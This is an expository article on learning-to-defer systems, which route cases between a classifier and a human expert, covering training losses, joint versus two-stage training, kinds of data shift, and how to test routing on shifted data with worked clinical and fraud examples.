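# Learning-to-defer systems when deployment data departs from training data

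## What a learning-to-defer system is and how it is trained

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that divides decisions between a model and an expert. A learning-to-defer system has two parts. The classifier assigns a label to an input, such as a diagnosis to a photograph. The deferral rule, which many papers call the rejector, takes the same input and either lets the classifier answer or passes the case to the expert, who is usually a person but can be another model. Developers train the system on past cases for which they have both the correct label and the expert's answer. They judge it by system accuracy, which is the share of all cases that end with the correct label, whether the classifier or the expert supplied it.

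A dermatology clinic might run such a system on photographs of skin lesions. The classifier diagnoses the cases it keeps, and a dermatologist, who can also examine the patient and order tests, diagnoses the deferred ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes fraud detection for online merchants, where thousands of purchases arrive each day and human analysts have time for only a small fraction of them, perhaps 5%, which is the deferral rate. In both settings, the rule misroutes a case when it keeps one that the expert is more likely to get right or defers one that the classifier is more likely to get right.

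### From the reject option to deferral

Classifiers that can reject a case instead of labelling it are much older than learning to defer. Chow (1957), working on character recognition, assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions and looked for the system with the best overall balance. In the common form of this reject option, the classifier outputs a probability for each class, and the system rejects the case if the highest probability is below a confidence threshold. If the penalty is 1 for an error and a fixed amount c for a rejection, the threshold is 1 − c. Raising it makes the accepted answers more reliable but leads to more rejections.

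*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated class probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. According to *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025), Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued in 2016 that thresholding confidence is generally suboptimal unless the classifier is already the best possible one, and they trained a separate rejection function alongside the classifier.

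None of this work took into account whoever receives the rejected cases. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) did so in *Predict Responsibly*, and named the approach learning to defer. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on the non-pigmented kind. A reject option would pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at non-pigmented melanoma, the model should answer even when its confidence is low, and if the doctor is excellent at some other condition, the model should pass those cases on even when it is fairly confident. They also proved that the reject option is the special case of their scheme in which the expert's expected loss is the same on every input.

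### The deferral loss and the best possible rule

Write x for the input, y for the correct label, m for the expert's answer and h(x) for the classifier's answer. The deferral rule r(x) equals 0 for a kept case and 1 for a deferred one. The deferral loss is then

L(h, r) = E( (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y} )

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the population of cases. The left-hand term counts the classifier's errors on kept cases, and the right-hand term counts the expert's errors on deferred cases. The loss is therefore 1 minus system accuracy. A developer who wants to account for the expert's time can add a penalty to the right-hand term.

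The rule that minimises this loss follows from looking at one input at a time. If the system keeps the case, the best the classifier can do is name the likeliest class, and its chance of error is 1 minus that class's probability. If the system defers, the chance of error is 1 minus the expert's chance of being right on this input. So, as Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove, the optimal rule is to defer when

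P(m = y | x) ≥ max over k of P(y = k | x)

Learning to defer replaces the reject option's fixed threshold, 1 − c, with one that varies with the input. The system should defer to an expert who is right 55% of the time on a certain kind of lesion if the most likely diagnosis has a probability of 0.5, but not to one who is right 95% of the time if that probability is 0.98. The expert can beat even the best possible classifier based on x, because the expert may have information that x leaves out, such as the feel of the lesion or the patient's history.

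### The softmax surrogate

The deferral loss counts mistakes, so it jumps between 0 and 1 and gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. Developers minimise a smooth substitute instead, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate needs only one change to an ordinary classification network: next to its K class outputs, the network gets an extra output for "defer". The network computes K + 1 scores, and the softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the total. This yields class outputs p₁ to p_K and a defer output q, all positive and together summing to 1. On a training case the loss is

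−log p_y − 1{m = y} · log q

The term −log p_y is the usual cross-entropy loss for classification, and it falls as the output for the correct label rises. The term with log q applies only if the expert answered correctly, and it falls as the defer output rises. On cases the expert got wrong, only the classification term remains, and because the outputs sum to 1, raising p_y tends to lower q. After training, the classifier's answer is the class with the largest p, and the system defers if q is at least as large as that p.

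Mozannar and Sontag proved that this surrogate is consistent, which means that the functions with the lowest possible average surrogate loss also make the optimal decisions. A small case shows why. Suppose that for some input two diagnoses have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and that the expert is right with probability 0.75. The average loss on such inputs is

−0.6 · log p₁ − 0.4 · log p₂ − 0.75 · log q

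The three weights sum to 1.75, and the loss is lowest when each output equals its weight's share of that sum: 0.6/1.75 = 0.343, 0.4/1.75 = 0.229 and 0.75/1.75 = 0.429. The defer output is the largest, so the system defers. The optimal rule also defers here, because 0.75 is more than 0.6. If the expert were right only half the time, the ideal outputs would be 0.4, 0.267 and 0.333, and the system would classify the case itself.

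### Estimating how often the expert is right

A clinic may want more from the system than a routing decision. It may want a forecast of the expert's accuracy on this case, for instance to tell a doctor how risky the deferral is. If the expert's chance of being right is a, the ideal defer output is q = a/(1 + a), and solving for a gives

a = q/(1 − q)

In the worked case, 0.429/0.571 gives 0.75. The formula gives a valid probability only when q is at most one half, but the softmax can output larger values. If a trained network outputs q = 0.6, the formula gives 1.5 as the probability that the expert is right.

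In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) trained the softmax system on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The system's estimate of the expert's accuracy exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images. In a related simulation with a more capable expert, using q itself as the estimate instead gave an average error of 37 percentage points.

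The routing decision can still be right when the estimate is impossible, because the system routes by comparing q with the class outputs, and a q of 0.6 exceeds all of them whatever it implies about the expert. The estimate causes harm when someone reads it as a risk or uses it to choose which deferrals matter most.

Verma and Nalisnick's alternative keeps the K + 1 scores and drops the shared total. Each score s passes through its own logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which gives a number between 0 and 1. With u₁ to u_K for the classes and v for the expert, the one-vs-all loss is

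−log u_y − Σ_(k≠y) log(1 − u_k) − 1{m = y} · log v − 1{m ≠ y} · log(1 − v)

The u terms train K separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each class against all the others. The v term trains a yes-or-no predictor of whether the expert will be right. The system defers if v is at least as large as the largest u. In the worked case, the ideal outputs are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.75. v can be read directly as a probability and can never exceed 1. This loss is also consistent.

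On the CIFAR-10 test, the average gap between forecast and actual expert accuracy was 7.58% with the softmax (after Verma and Nalisnick had capped its impossible values at 1) and 3.01% with one-vs-all. They also tried both losses on about 10,000 images of skin lesions. The expert was a second neural network that also received patient details and reached 74% accuracy. The distance between the forecast and true distributions of expert error was 26.7 with the softmax and 8.0 with one-vs-all. In these experiments, system accuracy with one-vs-all was as good or slightly better.

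A weakness of the one-vs-all loss is that the class outputs no longer form a single probability distribution. Verma and Nalisnick acknowledge this, and add that such classifiers may falter when data are scarce or some classes are rare. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, propose a hybrid with a softmax over the classes alone and a separate logistic output for each expert. They focus mainly on systems with many experts, where the shared softmax does worse. Under the shared softmax, a training case that six of eight experts get right counts seven times as much as it would in ordinary classification, so training concentrates on easy cases that most experts get right anyway.

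### Joint and two-stage training

With either surrogate above, developers fit the classifier and the deferral rule together using a single loss, which is called joint, or one-stage, training. In two-stage, or post-hoc, training, they first train a classifier as usual, then freeze it and fit only the deferral rule. In a simple version, they train a second model to estimate how likely the expert is to be right, and the system defers whenever that estimate is at least as high as the classifier's confidence.

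Mozannar and Sontag argue for joint training because a classifier with limited capacity should not use that capacity on cases the expert will handle. For example, an expert might be perfect on the larger of two groups of patients. A classifier that can draw only a straight boundary, if trained on its own, has to fit both groups and may classify neither well. If it is trained jointly with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group well while the rule sends the larger group to the expert.

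In 200 simulated problems of this sort, joint training beat the two-stage scheme by an average of 6.4 percentage points of system accuracy when the loss's classification term was switched off on every case the expert got right. The loss is provably consistent only with that term at full weight, and at that setting joint training only matched the two-stage scheme. The advantage was clearer with limited data. With 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10, the consistent joint loss reached 70.1% accuracy, against 62.3% for the two-stage scheme. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this gap partly to the two-stage scheme having two networks to fit.

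Leitão and colleagues object that specialisation makes the system brittle. A jointly trained classifier may be useless on the cases it normally defers, so if the fraud analysts are away for a day, nobody can decide those purchases properly. The classifier's score is also of little use to the analysts as advice on the cases they receive. In a two-stage system, the classifier has learned from every case, and a company can add a deferral rule to a model it already runs. Mozannar and Sontag's comparisons used test data from the same source as the training data, so they don't show which scheme works better when the data shift.

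### Ambiguity and lack of knowledge

A classifier can be unsure for two reasons. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) accordingly separates ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity (aleatoric uncertainty) means that the label is unclear even with ample data. For example, a benign and a malignant lesion may look identical in a photograph, and collecting more photographs would not help distinguish them. Lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) means that the training data held few or no similar cases. For example, the lesion may belong to a rare type, or the image may come from a faulty sensor.

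The optimal rule handles ambiguous inputs well. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 describe how labels split among inputs like x, and the rule compares that split with the expert's accuracy on the same inputs. For an unfamiliar input, the training data contains neither labels nor expert decisions for similar cases. The network still produces outputs, which may look confident, but it is extrapolating about both the diagnosis and the expert. Neither surrogate loss includes a term for how far x lies from the training data.

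Hendrickx and colleagues find the same division in how rejectors are built. Rejectors that use the classifier's output can catch ambiguous cases, while rejectors that are separate from the classifier and compare the input with the training set are typically used to catch novel ones.

### The data training needs, and what the guarantees cover

Standard training needs the input, the correct label and the expert's answer for every past case. The expert's answer is often the hardest to get. Fraud analysts, for example, review only the purchases they have time for, so their answers are missing for the rest. Mozannar and Sontag suggest training a model on the reviewed cases to predict where the expert errs, then using its predictions to fill the gaps. On CIFAR-10 images, with real human answers for 5,000 of them, this gave a system accuracy of 96.3%, against 95.1% for a two-stage baseline.

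Those 5,000 images were selected at random, but Leitão and colleagues point out that the method breaks down when the reviewed cases differ from the others, as in fraud detection, where analysts see the purchases for which the model's confidence was lowest. The correct labels can also be missing selectively, because the company never finds out whether a purchase it declined was fraudulent.

Consistency assumes unlimited data and a search over every possible function, not just those a given network can represent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) note that the softmax and one-vs-all surrogates lack realizable H-consistency, a property that consistency does not guarantee. Without it, minimising either surrogate within the developer's chosen family of models may fail to find a model that makes no errors, even if the family contains one. For finite data, Mozannar and Sontag bound how far a system fitted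 directly to the deferral loss can fall short of the best one in its family on two-class problems. The bound is looser for richer families and tighter with more data.

These results all concern the joint distribution of inputs, labels and expert answers that produced the training cases. A new camera changes the inputs, a revised diagnostic standard changes the labels, and a different dermatologist changes the answers. (The standard theory treats the expert as fixed, an assumption that *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) drops.) After any of these changes, the deferral loss is averaged over a different population, and neither consistency nor the bound limits the error there.

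## Finding out what has changed: the cases, the labels or the experts

A fall in system accuracy after deployment can have several causes, which need different fixes. For each input, the deferral rule compares the classifier's estimated chance of being right with the expert's. A change in the cases, the labels or the experts can make either or both estimates inaccurate. The estimates can also stay accurate while the cases get harder, and then no change to the routing will help.

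### What a wrong comparison costs

Suppose that the dermatology clinic's training cases fall into two groups: common lesions (group A, 80% of cases) and rarer ones (group B, 20%). The classifier is right on 95% of A and 70% of B. The dermatologist is right on 90% of A and 85% of B. The best rule keeps A and defers B, which gives a system accuracy of

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.93

The classifier alone would reach 0.90 and the dermatologist alone 0.89.

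If the rule kept group B as well, accuracy would drop by three points, which is the 15-point gap between classifier and dermatologist on B multiplied by B's 20% share. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove the general version for a fixed classifier. They study cascades, in which a small model hands some inputs to a larger and more expensive model that takes the expert's place. Leaving out the charge they put on each deferral, the accuracy that a rule r loses relative to the best rule r* is

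E( 1{r(x) ≠ r*(x)} · |P(m = y | x) − P(h(x) = y | x)| )

Misrouting a case lowers the chance of a correct diagnosis by the difference between the model's and the expert's chances of being right. An error in estimating those chances affects the routing only if it changes which of the two appears more likely to be right. If the dermatologist's accuracy on B fell from 0.85 to 0.75, deferring B would still be correct, but the clinic would get fewer diagnoses right.

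### Four kinds of change

**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while the relation between input and correct label, P(y | x), stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists different scanner manufacturers, different acquisition protocols and changing patient populations among the common causes in medical imaging.

Whether a mismatch is pure covariate shift depends on how the training cases were selected. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, illustrate this with a model that predicts tumour volume from contrast CT scans. If a research team discards noisy scans, its data have a different mix of images from the clinic's, but a scan of a given appearance still implies the same tumour volume. If patients who received little contrast agent are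 less likely to enter the data, the mismatch is no longer pure covariate shift, because the dose also affects the image and the same appearance therefore implies a different volume.

**A changed relation between input and label**, often called concept drift, is a change in P(y | x). Leitão and colleagues give the example of fraudsters who change their strategy in response to a detection system, so that types of purchases that used to be honest become suspect. The classifier's predictions and confidence for these purchases stay the same. The estimate of the expert's accuracy may also become less accurate, but not necessarily to the same degree, since an analyst who hears about the new trick can adapt within days.

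**Changed class frequencies** (also called prior probability shift, label shift or prevalence shift) alter P(y), while each class looks the same as before. For example, a disease may become more common without changing its appearance. Developers also cause this shift when they add extra cases of a rare disease to balance the training data. Dockès and colleagues note that Bayes' rule can correct the classifier's probabilities without retraining, by multiplying each class probability by the ratio of the new class frequency to the old one and then rescaling the results to sum to 1.

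A deferral system needs a second correction, because the expert's accuracy on an input is an average over the possible diagnoses. Suppose a lesion has a 20% chance of being melanoma, and the dermatologist is right about 95% of such lesions when they are melanoma and 80% when they are benign. The dermatologist's chance of being right is 0.83 and the classifier's is 0.80, so the system should defer. Now suppose melanoma falls from 10% to 5% of all cases, while the dermatologist and the classifier remain as good at recognising it as before. The lesion's chance of being melanoma drops to about 10.6%, which raises the classifier's chance of being right to 0.894 and lowers the dermatologist's to 0.816, so the system should keep the case.

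Jitkrittum and colleagues tested a shift of this type on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They trained a small and a large network on data in which some classes had 500 images and others only 50, then tested both on equal numbers of images from each class. The large network did better on the rare classes. A rule trained to predict which network would be right used this difference and beat a rule based only on the small network's confidence.

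**Changed experts** affect only the expert's side of the comparison. Mou and colleagues write the expert's accuracy as P_t(m_t = y | x), where t is a case's position in the working day, and hold the cases and labels fixed. The best classifier stays the same, but the best deferral rule now varies with t. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, give examples of longer-lasting changes in radiology: a stand-in from a neighbouring hospital, a new member of staff, and a radiologist whose judgement declines through illness. After such changes, the system may misroute cases by continuing to defer to someone who has become worse than the classifier, or by keeping cases that a more able newcomer would get right.

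| Change | What stays the same | Estimate at risk | Sign in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The correct label for a given input | Either one, on inputs that were rare or absent in training | A new camera, site or age group appears; accuracy within the familiar groups holds steady |
| Changed relation between input and label | The mix of inputs | The classifier's, and the expert's unless the expert adapts equally well | Kept cases go wrong more often at the same confidence, though the inputs look as they did |
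| Changed class frequencies | The appearance of each class | Both | The shares of confirmed diagnoses move; accuracy within each diagnosis holds steady |
| Changed experts | Inputs and labels | The expert's | Deferred cases of the same kind go wrong more often, from a certain date, hour or person onwards |

### Reading the signs

Correct labels often arrive late, so clinics look for shifts in unlabelled data first. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of doing this. An output test compares the class probabilities that the classifier gives to new images with those it gave to a reference set. A feature test uses a neural network to condense each image into a list of numbers, then measures the distance between the new lists and the reference ones.

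The output test was much better at detecting changes in disease frequency, which directly alter what the classifier predicts, while the feature test was better at detecting covariate shift. When Roschewitz and colleagues changed the mix of scanners in sets of 250 mammography exams, the output test detected 25% of the shifts. Every feature test except one that used a network with random weights detected at least 80%. On chest X-rays, the output test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women. A clinic that logs only the classifier's confidence and the deferral rate could therefore overlook a new scanner for a long time.

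To identify the kind of shift, Roschewitz and colleagues first estimate the new class frequencies from the classifier's outputs. They resample the reference set to match these frequencies and repeat the feature test. If the difference disappears, they attribute the shift to a change in class frequencies alone. If it persists, there is covariate shift, and they repeat the output test to see whether the class frequencies have changed too. The distinction matters because correcting for class frequencies can make the classifier's probabilities much worse when the real cause is a new scanner.

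Neither test can detect a change in the expert, because neither uses the expert's answers. Both can also miss a revised diagnostic standard, which can leave every image looking the same. The clinic needs confirmed outcomes to detect these changes. It can easily run the classifier on deferred cases and score its answers once the outcomes are known, but it can score the dermatologist only on cases the dermatologist has seen. To find out whether the classifier should still handle group A, the clinic has to send the dermatologist some group A cases that the rule would have left to the classifier.

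### Why covariate shift should be harmless, and why it is not

The optimal rule that Mozannar and Sontag derived depends only on the label probabilities and the expert's accuracy for each input, not on how often that input appears. Pure covariate shift changes only how often each input appears. So if the expert remains as reliable as before on each input, the best rule for the old cases is also the best rule for the new ones. System accuracy may still fall under this rule if hard inputs become more common.

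This argument applies to a rule that uses the true probabilities at every possible input. Developers have only a rule fitted to a finite sample. Jitkrittum and colleagues analyse a two-stage rule that learns to predict the gap between the two models' chances of being right, and they bound the accuracy it loses relative to the best rule by

2 · √(approximation error + estimation error)

The approximation error is the average squared distance between the true gap and the closest function in the developer's chosen family of models. The estimation error comes from limited data. It shrinks as the sample grows and is larger for richer families.

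The approximation error and the guarantee are both averages over the mix of cases that the sample came from. If the rule badly misjudges a type of lesion that makes up a thousandth of the training data, the mistake hardly affects the average. If that type makes up a fifth of the cases after deployment, the mistake counts 200 times as much. With so few training examples of that type, the developer is also unlikely to notice the mistake, let alone fit the rule correctly there. Small samples cause trouble even without a shift. In one of Jitkrittum and colleagues' experiments, a deferral rule with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units fitted its training set closely but failed on the test set.

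Limited capacity is a separate problem that more data of the same kind does not solve. A model too simple to fit all the cases will mainly fit the most common ones, so it can do poorly when the mix changes. Dockès and colleagues show this with participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained models on 90,000 people to predict who smoked, then tested them on 9,000 others, whose age distribution sometimes differed. Accuracy fell when the ages differed, but a flexible method based on decision trees did better than a linear model both with and without the shift.

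The usual remedy is importance weighting, which gives each training case a weight equal to its likelihood in the new data divided by its likelihood in the old. In the UK Biobank experiment, weighting helped the linear model but harmed the flexible one, which already fitted both young and old participants well and only became noisier. This is consistent with the theory in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and Kanagawa, 2023), which shows that weighting may be unnecessary when the model family contains the true function, but is needed to get the best approximation for the new cases when it does not, even if the family is flexible.

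When class frequencies change, even flexible models need importance weights. In simulations for *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022), leaving out the weights increased the error whether or not the model family was rich enough. However, *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that the weights can be unstable in finite samples, because a few cases may receive very large weights. Statisticians often raise the weights to a power between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction), but the best power depends on unknown features of the problem.

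Capacity matters for both the classifier and the deferral rule, since either can be too simple. Developers have good reason to keep the rule small. Jitkrittum and colleagues wanted theirs to add little computation, so they gave it only the classifier's class probabilities as input. Such a rule cannot distinguish a familiar lesion from an unfamiliar one if the classifier gives both the same probabilities.

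### The weakness that joint training can leave behind

Leitão and colleagues object that jointly trained classifiers are weak on the cases they normally defer. This weakness can stay hidden until the expert changes. For example, a jointly trained classifier might score only 0.50 on group B, instead of the original classifier's 0.70, because the dermatologist handles B anyway. System accuracy on the training mix would still be 0.93. If a new dermatologist scored 0.60 on B, the clinic could reach 0.90 by having the original classifier handle B. With the jointly trained classifier, it could reach only 0.88, by continuing to defer B.

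Joint training with several experts can weaken the classifier more broadly. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, trace this to the softmax surrogate's ideal outputs, in which each class probability is divided by 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. In the earlier example with diagnosis probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, going from one expert who is right 75% of the time to eight such experts shrinks the ideal class outputs from 0.343 and 0.229 to 0.086 and 0.057. A network trained on limited data can then more easily rank the two diagnoses in the wrong order.

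Liu and colleagues observed the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They added simulated dog experts one group of breeds at a time, each 85% accurate on its own five breeds, 75% accurate on other dogs and guessing at random on everything else. As experts were added, the classifier got worse, and eventually so did the whole system, even though in theory an extra expert can never lower the best achievable accuracy. The test involved no shift, but if the experts later became less reliable, the system would have to fall back on this weakened classifier.

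### Separating harder cases from misrouting

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) reports that learned deferral struggled under covariate shift when tested on images altered by blur or noise. Montreuil (2026), in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, says more generally that existing methods are not robust to shift. How much of the lost performance better routing could recover depends on what has changed.

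Suppose the clinic begins to receive patients with a kind of lesion that was absent from its training data, group C. The mix is now 60% A, 20% B and 20% C. The classifier scores 0.55 on C but is confident, so the rule keeps those cases. The dermatologist would score 0.80. System accuracy is

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.85

With C deferred, it would be 0.90. Of the eight points lost since training, three are due to the changed cases, because even correct routing would fall from 0.93 to 0.90. The other five are due to misrouting C, and equal the 25-point gap on C multiplied by its 20% share. Importance weighting could not have prevented the misrouting because, as Dockès and colleagues point out, no weighting can supply a group that is missing from the training data. The weight would be 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 for A and 1 for B, but 0.20 divided by zero for C.

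The deferral rate doesn't reveal the change either. It is still 20%, although correct routing would defer 40% of cases. Accuracy on kept cases falls from 0.95 to 0.85, but other changes can produce the same figures. Suppose, for example, that no group C cases arrive, but a revised diagnostic standard lowers the classifier's accuracy on A to 0.85 while the dermatologist, who has learned the new standard, stays at 0.90.

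| Situation | Accuracy on kept cases | Accuracy on deferred cases | System accuracy | With correct routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mix | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Group C arrives; expert scores 0.80 on it | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 (defer C) |
| Group C arrives; expert scores 0.50 on it | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 (keep C) |
| New standard; classifier scores 0.85 on A | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 (defer A) |
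| Expert's accuracy on B falls to 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.90 (keep B) |

The expert's decline stands out because results worsen only on the deferred cases. The arrival of group C and the new standard produce identical outcome figures, so the clinic has to look at the inputs to tell them apart. A feature test could detect the new lesions but not the new standard, which leaves the photographs unchanged.

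After identifying group C, the clinic still doesn't know whether to defer these cases to the dermatologist. If the dermatologist scores only 0.50 on them, deferring them would lower system accuracy to 0.84, so it is better to leave them with the classifier, even though it is wrong on 45% of them. In that case, all eight points are due to the changed cases. The clinic can't tell from its outcome records whether the dermatologist's score is 0.80 or 0.50, because the rule has never sent the dermatologist a group C case.

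## Testing the routing on shifted data, and what such tests have found

A test on shifted data can show how well the dermatologist would diagnose group C before patients depend on those diagnoses. The developer freezes the classifier and the deferral rule, runs them on cases that differ from the training data in a known way, asks experts to answer the same cases, and scores the whole system. The developer also needs to run the same test on cases like the training data, to tell faults the shift caused from faults the rule already had.

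### Building the test set

The easiest way to get shifted cases is to corrupt existing ones. A developer can add blur or noise to the same test images at several strengths, so that any difference in the results comes from the corruption and not from a change of patients. The correct labels stay the same, but the corruption may hide details needed for a diagnosis. Even the best possible classifier would then do worse, so a fall in accuracy doesn't prove misrouting. Artificially corrupted images may also look little like those from a new camera.

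Holding back a whole site or device comes closer to what happens in deployment. Konuk, Welch and colleagues did this in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (MICCAI 2024), using 17,119 ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries. They held back two hospitals in one test and 15 of the 21 ultrasound systems in another. A developer who copies this design has to train the classifier, set the deferral rule and choose the threshold without any data from the held-back site. Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their machines, so the result combines the effects of both.

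The third option is to hold back the most recent period for testing. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, divided a set of one million bank account applications by month. They trained a fraud classifier on the first three months and set its threshold on the fourth. They used months four to six to fit the rule that assigns cases, month seven to check it, and month eight for testing. A split by time includes the changes that actually occurred, in realistic proportions, but the developer still has to work out what kind of change they were.

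### Asking the experts about the same inputs

An expert's answer to a clean image is a poor guide to how the same expert would answer a noisy one. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gave its classifier CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, but drew the experts' answers from people who had labelled the original photographs. It also randomised each simulated expert's answers outside a few assigned classes, which left the experts right about 44% of the time. This design suited the paper's aim of testing whether a system that keeps learning can find the better expert for each case. But a developer who used it to decide whether to defer noisy images would overstate the value of deferral if noise also makes people less accurate.

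Experts also have to answer some of the cases that the rule would keep. Otherwise the test, like the clinic's records, can't show how accurate experts are on those cases. A random sample from each group is enough. If the dermatologist is right about 80% of the time, roughly 250 answers per group would estimate that figure to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. A clinic with three groups of interest would therefore need about 750 answers.

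That cost explains why developers seldom run such tests. In 2023, Alves and colleagues knew of only two public datasets of real human answers that suited systems with several experts. One held 4,374 chest X-rays read by 22 experts, and the other held 1,471 tweets labelled by 170 crowd workers, who averaged 87 tweets each. Konuk and colleagues' ultrasound data are unusually rich. They include assessments from 66 doctors, half with more than five years' experience, and about 14 doctors assessed each patient. The correct labels came from examining the tumour tissue.

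### What synthetic experts can show

Many developers simulate the experts instead. In *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues present OpenL2D, which generates synthetic experts with adjustable behaviour and workload limits. They used it to produce the decisions of 50 synthetic fraud analysts on 30,000 cases. They report that these analysts resemble real ones in their consistency and in how often they agree with each other, and that the ranking of learning-to-defer methods changes considerably with the experts available.

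The earlier FiFAR paper gives an example of such a reversal, in which a developer who tested with only one team of analysts would have picked the wrong assignment method for the other. Alves and colleagues compared two ways of assigning suspicious applications to analysts. One assigned them at random, and the other used a model of each analyst's errors to find the best assignment for a whole batch. They scored both with a loss that counts errors and weights a missed fraud more heavily than a false alarm. With one kind of analyst, random assignment did better, with a loss of 731 against 777. With analysts who relied on fewer features of each case, and were probably easier to model, the model-based method did better, with a loss of 737 against 764.

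Another advantage of synthetic experts is that each one answers every case. The developer also knows each expert's exact chance of error, having set it, and can freely vary absences and workloads.

The simulation is much less informative about unfamiliar cases. In FiFAR, it takes the correct label and flips it with a probability that depends on the case:

P(false alarm) = σ(β₀ − α · z)

P(missed fraud) = σ(β₁ + α · z)

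Here σ is the logistic function, and z is a weighted sum of the case's features and the classifier's score, divided by the overall size of the weights. β₀ and β₁ set the basic error rates, and α sets how strongly errors vary from case to case. With β₀ = β₁ = −2 and α = 1, the chance of each error is 12% at z = 0. At z = 4, the chance of a false alarm is 0.2% and the chance of missing a fraud is 88%, so the analyst approves almost everything. At z = −4, the analyst rejects almost everything.

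If a shift brings in cases with extreme values of z, the formula makes the synthetic analyst nearly always give the same answer. No one has observed a real analyst doing this. A test on such cases would measure the developer's assumption about the expert and how the rule responds to it. Alves and colleagues stress that their synthetic experts cannot replace people, and that training a system for real use would require real experts' decisions.

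### Why accuracy on kept cases is not enough

With both sets of answers, the developer can calculate system accuracy. Many evaluations instead plot the classifier's accuracy on kept cases at each deferral rate. This curve needs no expert answers, and a clinic can use it to judge how far to trust the diagnoses that nobody reviews, but it omits what happens to the deferred cases. If the classifier's confidence is at all informative, the curve rises as the system defers more of the cases it is least confident about. As Konuk and colleagues point out, judging the system by this curve would wrongly favor deferring every case.

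The clinic's shifted mix from the previous section shows the difference. Groups A, B and C make up 60%, 20% and 20% of cases. The classifier scores 0.95 on A, 0.70 on B and 0.55 on C, and the dermatologist scores 0.90 on A and 0.85 on B. Suppose the system defers group C first because the classifier does worst on it.

| Groups deferred | Deferral rate | Accuracy on kept cases | System accuracy if the dermatologist scores 0.80 on C | System accuracy if the dermatologist scores 0.50 on C |
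|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| C | 20% | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| C and B | 40% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| All | 100% | (none kept) | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Accuracy on kept cases is the same for both dermatologists. With the weaker one, deferring C raises that accuracy by seven points but slightly lowers the clinic's overall accuracy. The best routing for that dermatologist is to defer only B, which gives an overall accuracy of 0.85, but a system that orders cases by the classifier's accuracy never defers B alone.

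Konuk and colleagues replace the kept-case curve with a joint one. If τ is the share of cases the classifier keeps, then

JRC(τ) = R_m(τ) + R_h(τ)

R_m is the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps, and R_h is the doctors' errors on the rest, both as shares of all cases. Their sum is the deferral loss from the first section, and the curve plots it at every threshold τ, from the doctors' error rate at τ = 0 to the classifier's at τ = 1. If the system chose which cases to defer at random, the curve would be a straight line between those two points, so good routing puts the curve below that line.

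The choice of curve affected which methods looked best. On patients from familiar hospitals, SWAG and deep ensembles, two ways of estimating a network's uncertainty, had the best kept-case curves of seven methods. They tied for second to last on joint performance, averaged over thresholds at which the classifier kept at least half the cases. Joint performance was measured by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of positive cases found). The differences were small. Dividing the reported areas by the width of the range gives an average F1 of 0.780 for both, against 0.788 for an ordinary network. Part of the reversal may also arise because the kept-case curves use error rates and the joint curves use F1.

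### The gap to the best possible routing

A developer can't tell from system accuracy alone whether a better rule was available. To find out, the developer divides the shifted cases into groups that the system could recognise from the input, estimates the accuracy of the model and the expert in each group, and calculates what the system would have scored if the more accurate of the two had answered in each group. The difference between that score and the system's actual score is the accuracy lost to misrouting. For the clinic's original rule, the loss is five points with the dermatologist who is stronger on group C and zero with the one who is weaker on it.

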